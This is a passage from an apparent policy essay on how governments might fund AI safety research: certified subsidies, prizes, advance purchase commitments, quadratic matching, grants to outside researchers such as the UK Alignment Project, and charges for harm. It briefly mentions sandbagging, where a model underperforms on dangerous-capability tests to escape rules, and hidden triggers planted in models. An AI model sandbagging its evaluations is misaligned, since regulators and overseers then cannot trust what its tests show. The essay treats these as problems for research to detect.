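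The 75 percent subsidy leads to the same amount of work but costs more, at 75, because it pays three quarters of the cost of every unit, including those the developer would have done without help. The fixed grant leaves the developer no better off than before, and taxpayers keep the difference of 18.75.

| Case | Real safety work | Benefit minus cost of work | Grant | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
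| No subsidy | 6.25 | 43.75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 75% subsidy, all work genuine | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Fixed grant, accurate test | 100 | 100 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| Fixed grant, test passable at 25 units | 25 | 75 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Fixed grant, test passable with no extra work | 6.25 | 43.75 | 56.25 | 62.5 |

Now suppose the test is meant to require 100 units of work, but a developer can pass it with 25. The developer does only 25, because further work would cost more than it brings in. Society loses 75 units of safety work and 25 of net benefit. The government also pays far too much, since a grant of 6.25 would have been enough to get 25 units.

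Even with the weak test, net benefit is 31.25 higher than without a subsidy, which is more than half of the possible gain. But a public certificate would overstate how safe the system was, and the example leaves out any harm from customers or regulators relying on the certificate.

Certification does not make the scheme harder to cheat. A developer that could falsely claim 75 of its 100 units under the 75 percent subsidy would also do only 25 units of real work. The fixed grant would waste less public money, but the same amount of safety work would be lost. The advantage of certification therefore depends on whether auditors can judge a system's safety better than they can check a company's accounts.

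A different weakness of fixed grants is that a slightly low offer achieves nothing. If the developer actually keeps 20 percent of the benefit instead of 25 percent, it needs a grant of 64 to do 100 units. It would turn down 56.25 and do only 4 units, for a net benefit of 36. Under the 75 percent subsidy it would do 64 units, for a net benefit of 96. A government can guard against this by offering more. A fixed grant of 75, the cost of the original subsidy, would persuade any developer that keeps at least about 13 percent of the benefit.

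A safety standard can also do harm if it covers the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialists that adapt its technology, with a minimum safety level that can apply to either. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, rules aimed only at the specialists' applications can make products less safe. A subsidy for certified safety could have the same problem if certification tested only the finished applications and the general-purpose developer left the safety work to its customers.

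### Proposals for certified and conditional payments

Some American proposals put conditions on spending without requiring that the result be certified. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The credit would apply only to spending above the previous year's level. Developers would have to publish their findings, with exceptions for security, and maintain a published policy for managing the risks of more capable models. An official can check that such a policy exists, but its existence does not establish that a model is safe.

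In the worked example, a 25 percent credit would raise safety work from 6.25 to about 11 units. If it covered only the increase, it would cost the government just 1.2 and raise net benefit by nearly 12. That is an excellent return, but it would be hard to repeat. A developer that kept spending 11 would get nothing in the second year, while one that dropped back to 6.25 that year could claim the credit again by raising its spending in the third.

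Arbel also supports a tax credit for developers' safety research. He admits that the most serious objection is that safety work is hard to tell from capability work, especially as scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. He replies that developers already have plenty of reason to invest in capabilities, so they would be irrational to build elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies, particularly given the risk to their reputations. But a developer doesn't need to divert anything if it can relabel its existing capability work as safety research.

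Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Usage Credit" is closer to a certified subsidy. Businesses and individuals would get a tax credit, for example 10 percent of the price, for buying AI services that had passed a safety certification. The certificate would cover properties that customers may undervalue, such as how well a model resists attacks and avoids deceptive behaviour. Foreign developers could qualify too, which would give them a reason to meet American standards. He compares the credit to US tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. But energy use is much easier to measure than deception, and a credit tied to sales would also encourage people to use more AI.

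*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes a penalty. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. This would reduce the net cost to taxpayers and put some pressure on developers that ignored the credits.

Government could reward certification with legal protection instead of money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection costs the government nothing directly, but people harmed by such misuse could lose a route to compensation. It also removes one of the developer's reasons to prevent misuse, so certification would have to require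 more safety than the threat of lawsuits already produces.

A government that subsidises certified safety must also decide who hires the certifier. In 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five private certifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. A subsidy would make this worse, because the developer would be paying for an opinion that entitled it to public money. The government could appoint and pay the certifiers itself, but they would still need a test that reliably indicates safety. Without one, the government could instead pay for particular results that are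 easier to recognise than the safety of a whole system.

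## The view that government should reward results or match contributions

A government can use prizes and advance purchase commitments to pay for results without measuring the effort behind them. Under a matching grant, private contributors choose the projects and the government adds to what they give.

### Prizes

A prize pays whoever first publishes a result that meets conditions the government set in advance. Suppose the British government wants a method for finding hidden triggers, which are words or phrases that make an AI model misbehave. A developer would have to spend £10 million on the attempt and has a one-in-five chance of success. It will try only if its expected winnings, a fifth of the prize, at least cover that cost, so the prize must be at least £50 million.

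On average, this costs the government no more than a £10 million grant, because it pays £50 million one time in five and otherwise pays nothing. But the developer carries the risk and has to finance the work. If it spends the money at the start, waits three years and needs a return of 15 percent a year, the prize has to be £76 million. Leaving aside that return, a developer that expects its own business to gain £20 million from the method, even after publication, would need a prize of only £30 million.

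Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to check. One of his examples is a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer at once. He also suggests a prize for using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The winner would have to catch a minimum share of the strong model's malicious actions using a fixed amount of computing power.

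Several developers may compete for the same prize, and the more their approaches differ, the less of their work is wasteful duplication. In the table, each competitor spends £10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. If several succeed, each of them is equally likely to win the prize.

| Competitors | Chance that somebody succeeds | Prize needed to attract them all | Government's average payment |
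|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 20% | £50 million | £10 million |
| Five with unrelated approaches | 67% | £74 million | £50 million |
| Five whose approaches all work or all fail together | 20% | £250 million | £50 million |

Competition between unrelated approaches more than triples the chance of a result. If everyone tries the same approach, the government pays five times as much without raising that chance.

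Prizes make such duplication more likely because competitors have a reason to keep early findings secret. Delaney's remedy is to pay smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share them. Other teams would then know which approaches to avoid. But a judge who rewards failures has to distinguish serious attempts from token ones, which brings back some of the difficulty of measuring effort.

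Other goals are hard to specify. Delaney doubts that anyone could write detailed technical conditions for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the conditions are badly chosen, competitors will meet them without solving the problem. A panel of experts could judge entries instead, but panels take up experts' time, and competitors can tailor their work to the judges' tastes. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for convincing a diverse panel that alignment is solved, though he prefers to reward smaller advances along the way.

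As with certified subsidies, small groups may need part of the money upfront. They are also likely to care more about a cash prize than large developers do, so Delaney suggests that some prizes could exclude the leading AI companies.

### Advance purchase commitments

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or to subsidise others' purchases of it. The best-known example is for vaccines, where economists call such a promise an advance market commitment. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* explains that donors promise to add a fixed amount to the price of each dose if a company develops a specified vaccine and sells it for close to its manufacturing cost. The extra payment makes the vaccine worth developing, and the price limit keeps it affordable.

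Donors committed $1.5 billion to try this with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection. They paid a premium on the first doses, and companies agreed to keep supplying poor countries at lower prices afterwards (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). According to Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, companies developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children received them, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

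These figures cover everything the vaccines achieved, including the effects on children who would have received a vaccine anyway through ordinary aid. *Unjournal Evals*, The Unjournal's set of public reviews of the study, recommends further checks on the study's estimates. The pilot is good evidence that donors can define a product in advance and pay for it on a large scale, but weaker evidence about how much the promise to pay added.

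Delaney proposes a similar commitment for devices that would limit a data centre to inference, which means running models that are already trained. Countries could use such devices to verify an agreement not to train more powerful models. Suppose a device costs £40 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working. The extra payments must then total at least £80 million, or £800 on each of the first 100,000 devices.

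Unlike a prize winner, the manufacturer earns nothing unless somebody wants the product, so demand serves as a useful second test. But data-centre owners have little reason to restrict their own machines unless a law or treaty requires it, so the government might have to be the buyer. Payment per unit also doesn't suit a published research method, because anyone can copy it for free.

### How quadratic matching works

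Matching grants can support research that nobody can describe well enough to offer a prize for it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay fees into a compulsory government insurance programme, and that the government use some of the revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research. Developers and partner institutions would propose projects, and each developer could give as much as it liked to any project.

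The matching rule comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²

Here *F* is the project's total funding and each *c* is one contribution. If three developers give £1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1)² = £9 million, of which the government pays £6 million. If one developer gives £3 million, the project receives only that £3 million. The government adds more when several companies contribute because their support is a sign that the benefit spreads beyond any one of them.

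The rule corrects free-riding among the contributors. Let *V*ᵢ(*F*) be the project's value to developer *i*, and let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so that *F* = *S*². Each developer chooses its contribution *c*ᵢ to maximise *V*ᵢ(*F*) − *c*ᵢ.

1. An extra pound from developer *i* raises the project's funding by *S*/√*c*ᵢ pounds. With three equal contributors, this is £3.
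2. The developer keeps giving until its last pound brings it exactly £1 of value. This happens when *V*ᵢ′(*F*) × *S*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, where *V*ᵢ′(*F*) is the value to it of one more pound of funding.
3. Rearranging gives *V*ᵢ′(*F*) = √*c*ᵢ/*S*.
4. Adding this up for all the developers gives *S*/*S* = 1 on the right. The last pound of funding is therefore worth exactly £1 to the developers as a group, which is the condition for the amount that is best for them together.

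Without matching, each developer stops contributing when the last pound is worth £1 to itself. With three identical developers, that pound is worth £3 to the group, so the project is too small. A fixed match of £2 for every £1 would also correct this case, but it would triple the funding of a project that benefits only one company. The quadratic rule adjusts the match to the number of contributors and the size of their gifts.

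### Users' benefits and the cost of the match

This calculation counts only the contributors. Suppose a project with funding *F* is worth 2√*F* to each of three developers and 6√*F* to users and the public combined, all in millions of pounds. The ideal funding, counting everyone, is £36 million.

| Case | Each developer gives | Government gives on users' behalf | Matching payment | Project receives | Total benefit minus cost |
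|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | £0.33 million | 0 | 0 | £1 million | £11 million |
| Matching for developers only | £1 million | 0 | £6 million | £9 million | £27 million |
| Government also contributes for users | £1 million | £9 million | £24 million | £36 million | £36 million |

Matching the developers' gifts produces £9 million, which is the best amount for them but only a quarter of the best amount for everyone. The government can fix this by contributing too, since the rule will match its contribution as well. But to choose the right amount, it has to estimate what the research is worth to users, which is the kind of judgement matching was supposed to avoid.

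Trout instead proposes insurance fees that rise with the risk a developer creates, so research that protected the public would also save developers money. If the fees were accurate, the developers' contributions would already reflect the public's benefit. The scheme depends on estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened, which Trout would do by surveying experts.

Using the fees to pay for the match creates another problem. If the three developers in the example expected to bear a third of each matching payment, they would contribute less, and the project would receive about £3.2 million instead of £9 million. Buterin and colleagues note that this problem largely disappears when the money comes from outside the group. Trout's scheme would avoid it if the government set the fees by risk alone and did not raise them to pay for larger matches.

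Users could also contribute for themselves, but matching their contributions would soon become expensive. If 1,000 people gave £10 each, the rule would turn their £10,000 into £10 million. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied two rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that uses the rule to fund open-source software. Within four days, the matches due in the main categories exceeded the money available. When this happens, Gitcoin scales down every project's match, which weakens the reason to contribute.

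### Collusion and false identities

A developer could cheat by pretending to be several contributors. If three companies it secretly controlled each gave £1 million to a project run by its own staff, the project would receive £9 million. The problem is severe in online voting systems with a similar rule. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates that an attacker with many false identities could match the honest voters of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less than when votes are proportional to money. A government can check who owns a few large AI companies much more easily than it can identify anonymous internet users, but a developer might still pass money through a friendly foundation or customer.

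Collusion between real companies is harder to prevent. Suppose three developers each give £1 million to a worthless project, which receives £9 million in total and secretly returns it to them in equal shares. Each makes a profit of £2 million. None of them has a reason to drop out, because if one withheld its contribution but still took a third, the project would receive £4 million and that developer would make only £1.3 million.

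If the government pays only a tenth of the full match, the project receives £3.6 million, and each developer makes £0.2 million by taking part but about £0.7 million by withholding its contribution. A smaller match therefore makes the conspiracy unstable, but it also reduces support for honest projects.

Companies that take part in repeated funding rounds can also trade contributions. Pasquini shows that two participants can keep backing each other's projects if they expect to meet again, because each can punish a partner that stops. In the Gitcoin rounds, project teams returned at least 20 percent of the contributions they received from other teams. Some of this may have been honest support, but a handful of AI developers would find such favours easier to arrange than hundreds of software projects did.

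Matching therefore still requires auditors to check that projects do real research. It also cannot stop developers from favouring research that improves their products, as research on human feedback did. If several developers wanted the same capability improvement and could present it as safety work, the government would match their contributions generously.

### Competition law

Rival developers may hesitate to fund research together because competition law restricts agreements between competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most joint safety research would probably be legal under this second approach.

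A US law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits and harms of research contracts between competitors. It also lets the companies limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead expects the act to cover the joint design and testing of safety evaluations. The act does not protect agreements to divide markets or restrict what the companies sell. A grant that required developers to agree with each other to pause a dangerous model could therefore cause legal trouble, although a pause required by law would not.

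Uncertainty about the law can deter companies even from legal cooperation. The US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, urges them to issue new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. Restoring the old ones might not be enough. They presumed joint research to be lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it, a condition unlikely to be met if all the leading developers backed the same project.

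Rivals already fund some research together. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes an independently run fund of more than $10 million from leading developers and philanthropists. Quadratic matching could work in a similar way, with each developer deciding separately what to give. The government could forbid contributors to discuss their gifts with each other, which would reduce the legal risk and make collusion harder.

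### When upfront grants work better

Payment for results works badly when nobody can say in advance what would count as success. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a prize announced in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles won in 1997. The goal was clear, even though it took almost 90 years to reach. Research into how neural networks form goals has no such obvious end point.

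Carnehl and colleagues think grants are most useful for early research, whose value may become clear only much later. At that stage, it can be efficient to let researchers choose their own questions, even if some pursue unhelpful ones. Grants can also pay for equipment and training, and they draw on researchers' curiosity and desire for recognition.

Researchers may take the money and do something else. One remedy is to refuse further grants to anyone who delivered nothing. Suppose a team can save £1 million by neglecting its project, and its next grant would be worth £3 million to it. The threat works only if the team thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of having another idea worth funding. In Carnehl and colleagues' model, the government gives every applicant a first grant and then funds only those who delivered. Researchers with few ideas take one grant and produce nothing, while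 the productive ones keep working.

Deadlines help too, because a team that has made no progress can always blame bad luck. If the government also pays a bonus for success, the bonus should not grow over time, or the team will gain by waiting. But a grantmaker that wants risky research should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, since rewards for quick results push researchers towards low-risk projects. A survey of American professors suggests that longer grants encourage riskier work, but only among those with long-term job security.

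Choosing whom to fund is also difficult. Inaccurate reviews give poor proposals a better chance, which attracts more of them. If a government sets each field's budget according to demand, it will tend to give too much to the fields that reviewers find hardest to judge, which could easily include safety research.

Thorough reviews are expensive, but the government does not need to check every applicant. In one model, it asks applicants to rate their own projects and checks only the highest-rated one, and only if its rating exceeds an announced threshold. An applicant whose claim proves false loses the grant. If no rating exceeds the threshold, the government chooses by lottery. This gives applicants no reason to exaggerate, assuming a review can uncover everything they know.

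The threat of losing future grants is weaker when researchers have other sources of money. A developer that spends billions on computing power would hardly notice losing a £10 million grant, but a university group that depends on grants would have to take the threat seriously.

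## The view that government should fund outside researchers instead

Government could give public money to universities, non-profits and public research institutes instead of AI developers. One argument for this is that a university group that depends on grants is easier to hold to its promises than a developer that hardly needs the money. Outsiders also have much less ordinary spending to relabel as safety work, because they are not building more powerful models.

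### Why pay outsiders

Academics build their careers on publications, so other people can usually use what they discover. Few sell a product that safety research would make more profitable, and most cannot pay for large experiments themselves. A grant to them is therefore less likely than a grant to an AI company to pay for work the recipient would have done anyway, although a charitable foundation might have funded some of it.

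Outsiders can also pursue ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent teams should explore theoretical ideas, including research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as models improve. A company that has built its products around those methods has less reason to fund such research.

Some findings would also be inconvenient for a developer. If a model underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, it might avoid rules that would otherwise apply to it. So developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do and may invest too little in detecting hidden abilities, according to O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) in *Expert Survey*, who add that Anthropic and others have done some work on this.

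Outside grants look expensive at first, because the government normally pays the full cost. In the worked example from the opening section, a 75 percent subsidy costs the government 75 and raises a developer's real safety work from 6.25 units to 100. Relabelling makes the developer's work more expensive:

| Who gets the money | Public cost | Extra safety work | Public cost per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
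| Developer, all work genuine | 75 | 93.75 | 0.80 |
| Developer, 40 units relabelled | 75 | 53.75 | 1.40 |
| Outside group, as productive as the developer | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Outside group, half as productive | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |

Government gets more for its money by funding an equally productive outside group once the developer can relabel about 19 of its 100 units. If the outside group is half as productive, the developer remains the better buy until it can relabel about 56. Both figures assume that the outside group would have done nothing without the grant and that the developer does not cut its own safety work in response.

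### What outsiders cannot do

Outside researchers' productivity depends largely on how well they can work without a developer's unreleased models and computing power. An outside team cannot study how a dangerous ability develops during training if the developer releases only the finished model. It also cannot check whether a new training method works on the largest models, because training one costs far more than a research grant.

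A government can buy outside researchers computing time or credits for an API, which lets their software use a company's model. But an API normally returns only the model's answers, which are of limited use to researchers who study its inner workings. Those researchers can use models that companies release for download, though these may differ from the most capable ones.

A public institute may get better access to AI models than other outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful AI models, has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. But a developer that provides access voluntarily can withdraw it, and no outside researcher can make a developer use a method that works.

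### The Alignment Project

The Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside research, on 30 July 2025. The government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, describes a £15 million fund for researchers at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to more than £27 million.

The first round of grants attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, fewer than 8 percent of the total. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging £450,000 from a total of £27 million.

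Applicants began with a short outline. If it made the shortlist, a researcher from the Institute helped them to develop a full proposal, which a separate panel then judged. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria:

- The proposal addresses the Project's research priorities.
- The plan is realistic within its budget and timetable.
- The approach is new.
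- The results will be of practical use, and the team has a plan for spreading them.
- The team has the skills and resources to deliver.

None of these addresses whether the work would have happened without the grant, although applicants had to explain why they needed the money. The Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, was stricter. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says the fund sought research that would not otherwise occur.

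Successful teams receive funding for all their eligible costs, including salaries, but not for lobbying or equipment meant mainly for use after the project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that teams are paid monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and that funders may end a grant or ask for a partial refund if a team does not finish. These checks can show that a team carried out its project, but not how much safer the results will make AI. The recommended project lengths are also short for fundamental research, at four to six months for projects the Institute funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general.

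The terms do not guarantee that everyone can use the results. Researchers own their intellectual property and give the Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. But the funders set any publication limits case by case, and projects with venture capital may have to protect commercial information. A government that funds research for its spillovers could instead make publication the default, with exceptions for results that would help attackers.

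Companies that apply may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for shares. Under British subsidy law, a business may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the past three fiscal years. This limit generally does not apply to universities and charities.

### Developers among the funders

The Alignment Project spends private as well as public money. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, supported it from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The other backers include government bodies in Canada and Australia, British research agencies and philanthropic funders. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. The announcements include no figure for any other single contributor, so it is unclear how much of the total is public money.

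Through these contributions, some of the companies likely to benefit from the research are helping to pay for it. The contributions also make outside researchers partly dependent on companies whose systems they study. The AI Security Institute lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, which could allow a developer to favour research that suits its business. OpenAI says its grant did not influence selection and only funded more of the proposals that had already passed review. That is plausible for the first round, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI's announcement. In any future round, the government could protect the researchers' independence by pooling all contributions and giving developers no say over individual projects.

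Expert advisers can have conflicts of interest too. One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is on the Project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but the field is small, so the people best able to advise on proposals are often those most likely to submit them.

Outside research can also help developers build more powerful models. A Stanford team is testing a training method meant to make what a model learns easier to predict, which could help people steer the model towards safer behaviour. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Developers can use the published results for any purpose.

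### What happened to the second round

In February 2026 the government announced a second round for that summer in the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute made the same promise when it announced the awards. But by mid-August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason there, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

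The change weakens one of the main arguments for funding outsiders. The threat of losing the next grant gives researchers a reason to deliver only if they expect another grant to be available. Uncertain funding also makes it harder for a university to hire people for several years at a time, and those people may take jobs with AI developers instead.

In October 2026 the government pledged another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as supporting the Institute's testing and research, including tests of new AI systems and the development of technical standards. The announcement does not mention grants to outside researchers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government had pledged £240 million to the Institute in its 2025 spending review.

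The new pledge is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. It strengthens a public body that can test models without depending on developers for its main income, but it does not replace the missing second round. A testing institute mostly finds flaws in existing models, and universities may be better placed to develop methods that nobody has asked for yet.

### Who pays when the benefits cross borders

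When a government funds published safety research, developers in every country can use the results. The Alignment Project also funds researchers abroad, and its first 60 projects are in eight countries.

A country can benefit when foreign developers use the safety research it funds. Many people in Britain use American AI models, so a British-funded safety method may protect them only if American developers adopt it. But a government that weighs only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little. Blomquist and colleagues describe countries free-riding on each other in the same way companies do.

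Suppose ten similar countries would benefit equally from a research programme. With a budget of *F* million pounds, the programme is worth 2√*F* million pounds to each country and 20√*F* million to all ten together. Each group of funders chooses the budget that is best for its own members and shares the cost equally.

| Who pays | Total budget | Each funder pays | Each funder's net gain | Each other country's gain |
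|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million | £2 million |
| Four countries | £16 million | £4 million | £4 million | £8 million |
| All ten countries | £100 million | £10 million | £10 million | None left out |

Pooling makes every country better off than if one paid alone, but each still has an incentive to free-ride. If one of the ten left and the other nine adjusted their budget, the nine would still spend £81 million, and the country that left would gain £18 million instead of £10 million. A pool therefore works better if members contribute only if other countries join, or if they receive something that outsiders do not, such as a say in research priorities.

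A large country may act without a pool. Blomquist and colleagues call states a "privileged group" if they have enough resources, and would gain enough, to provide a public good whatever others do. If one country received half the worldwide benefit in the example, it would spend £25 million by itself. That is far more than a small country would spend, but only a quarter of the ideal amount.

Countries may also disagree about what to share. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also advances AI capabilities, so sharing it can spread capabilities with military uses. A joint fund is therefore easier among allies, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, than among rivals.

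### The industry's fund and American proposals

Developers could pay for outside research without government involvement. The industry's AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from developers and philanthropists, compared with about $36 million for the Alignment Project. The fund costs taxpayers nothing, so there is no risk of public money replacing private money. But its size depends on what developers and philanthropists choose to give, and $10 million is tiny next to the leading developers' revenues.

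American proposals rely more on public agencies. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to neglect basic research on how new abilities emerge and on failures that arise when many AI systems interact and nobody is clearly liable.

Under the plan, the government would make AI reliability and security an official research priority. A fellowship costing about $40 million a year would support young researchers and recruit others to award small, fast grants. The plan would also create a consortium of government, universities and AI companies, led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science. Companies would provide access to their models and computing power. In return, they would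 get shared intellectual property, early access to the results, and publicly funded researchers working on their problems.

The consortium could solve the access problem, but the companies would keep full commercial rights and the government could use the results for its own purposes, so other companies and the public might get less than they would from open publication. Researchers working on the companies' problems could also drift towards ordinary product development. The consortium would then be subsidizing developers by giving them researchers' time instead of money.

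Kraprayoon wanted the White House to include this priority in the AI Action Plan it was then preparing. The plan, published in July 2025, recommended a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, but did not itself fund it. Kraprayoon estimates that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into the field and running a $5–10 million fellowship pilot, but thinks the full proposal needs dedicated funding from Congress.

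### Which research public money could advance

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, with Kraprayoon among them, asked experts where a modest amount of money would do most good. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas on a scale of 1 to 5, and 53 took part. Importance meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. A selection of the results shows how much the two can differ:

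| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
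| Protecting model weights from theft | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The exact ranking means little because first place rests on three or four opinions. Experts also rated areas within their own expertise, so it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one both important and tractable. The result for hidden abilities is firmer because it rests on 16 ratings, and it supports paying outsiders for work that developers have a reason to neglect. The survey closed in March 2025, so it predates more than a year of rapid progress in AI.

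Theoretical research ranked near the bottom of the survey, although the Alignment Project funds projects in mathematics and learning theory and OpenAI wants independent researchers to do more conceptual work. The survey's definitions explain part of the disagreement. Theory rarely produces measurable progress in two years, and it may be most valuable if current methods fail. A government could reasonably use short grants for tests and monitoring, and longer ones for theory.

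Experts considered some research areas important but hard to advance with $10 million. Most of these concern security, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. Outside researchers can design the protections, but only the developer can install them in its own systems, and a grant to a university gives the developer no reason to do so.

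## The view that developers should bear the cost

Making a developer pay for the harm its systems do gives it a reason to install protections, whoever designs them. Supporters argue that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, as a factory should pay to clean up its smoke. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities according to the damage they do to others, and economists still call such charges Pigouvian taxes. Fines, legal liability and compulsory insurance apply the same principle.

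### Taxing harm compared with subsidising prevention

If one more unit of safety work would prevent $3 of harm to outsiders, a government can pay the developer $3 for doing it or charge the developer $3 for leaving it undone. Both policies give the developer the same $3 incentive to do the work, but they differ in who ends up with the money.

In the worked example from the opening section, a developer that spends *e* on safety work gains 5√*e* and others gain 15√*e*. Suppose that others gain only because the work reduces the expected harm from the developer's own system, which would be 200 without any safety work. If the developer has to pay for the expected harm, it maximises 5√*e* − *e* − (200 − 15√*e*). Its best choice is *e* = 100, the same as under the 75 percent subsidy.

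| Policy | Real safety work | Expected harm to others | Payment | Developer's profit from safety work and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 162.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 75% subsidy | 100 | 50 | Receives 75 | 25 |
| Charge equal to expected harm | 100 | 50 | Pays 50 | −100 |

The difference in profit affects who enters the market. A company that would earn 50 from the rest of its AI business makes 75 in total with the subsidy, so it enters. But its safety work costs 100 and brings it only 50, and its system still does 50 of expected harm, so society loses 50 overall. The charge would keep this company out. The subsidy is still better than no policy, under which the company would enter, do little safety work and cost society 106.

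A charge can also keep out a company that society would want, because customers may value its products much more than they pay for them. Training costs already exclude most companies from the frontier, so a subsidy might mainly keep struggling developers in the market.

### Knowledge that helps rivals

A charge for harm doesn't reward a developer for knowledge that its rivals use. Suppose only 10√*e* of the outside benefit is reduced harm from the developer's own system, and the other 5√*e* is knowledge that rivals use for free. The charge now leads the developer to do 56 units of safety work instead of the ideal 100.

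Adding a 25 percent subsidy brings the work back to 100. This costs the government 25, a third of what it would spend using a subsidy alone, while the charge raises 100. Making developers pay for harm is therefore compatible with a smaller subsidy for shared research.

Charges might also create a market for safety knowledge, since a rival would pay for a method that reduced its own charges. This could work for software or a testing service, but less well for an idea that anyone can copy after hearing it. A developer might keep such an idea secret so that its rivals continue to pay higher charges.

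### How insurance premiums could reward safety

Charging a developer after a disaster does little good if it cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $0.5 billion because it cannot lose more than its assets.

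Bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits, which can make a company more careful. But Trout points out that a company may skimp on safety if it fears failing commercially more than being sued. It may also expect the government to rescue it or pay for the emergency response.

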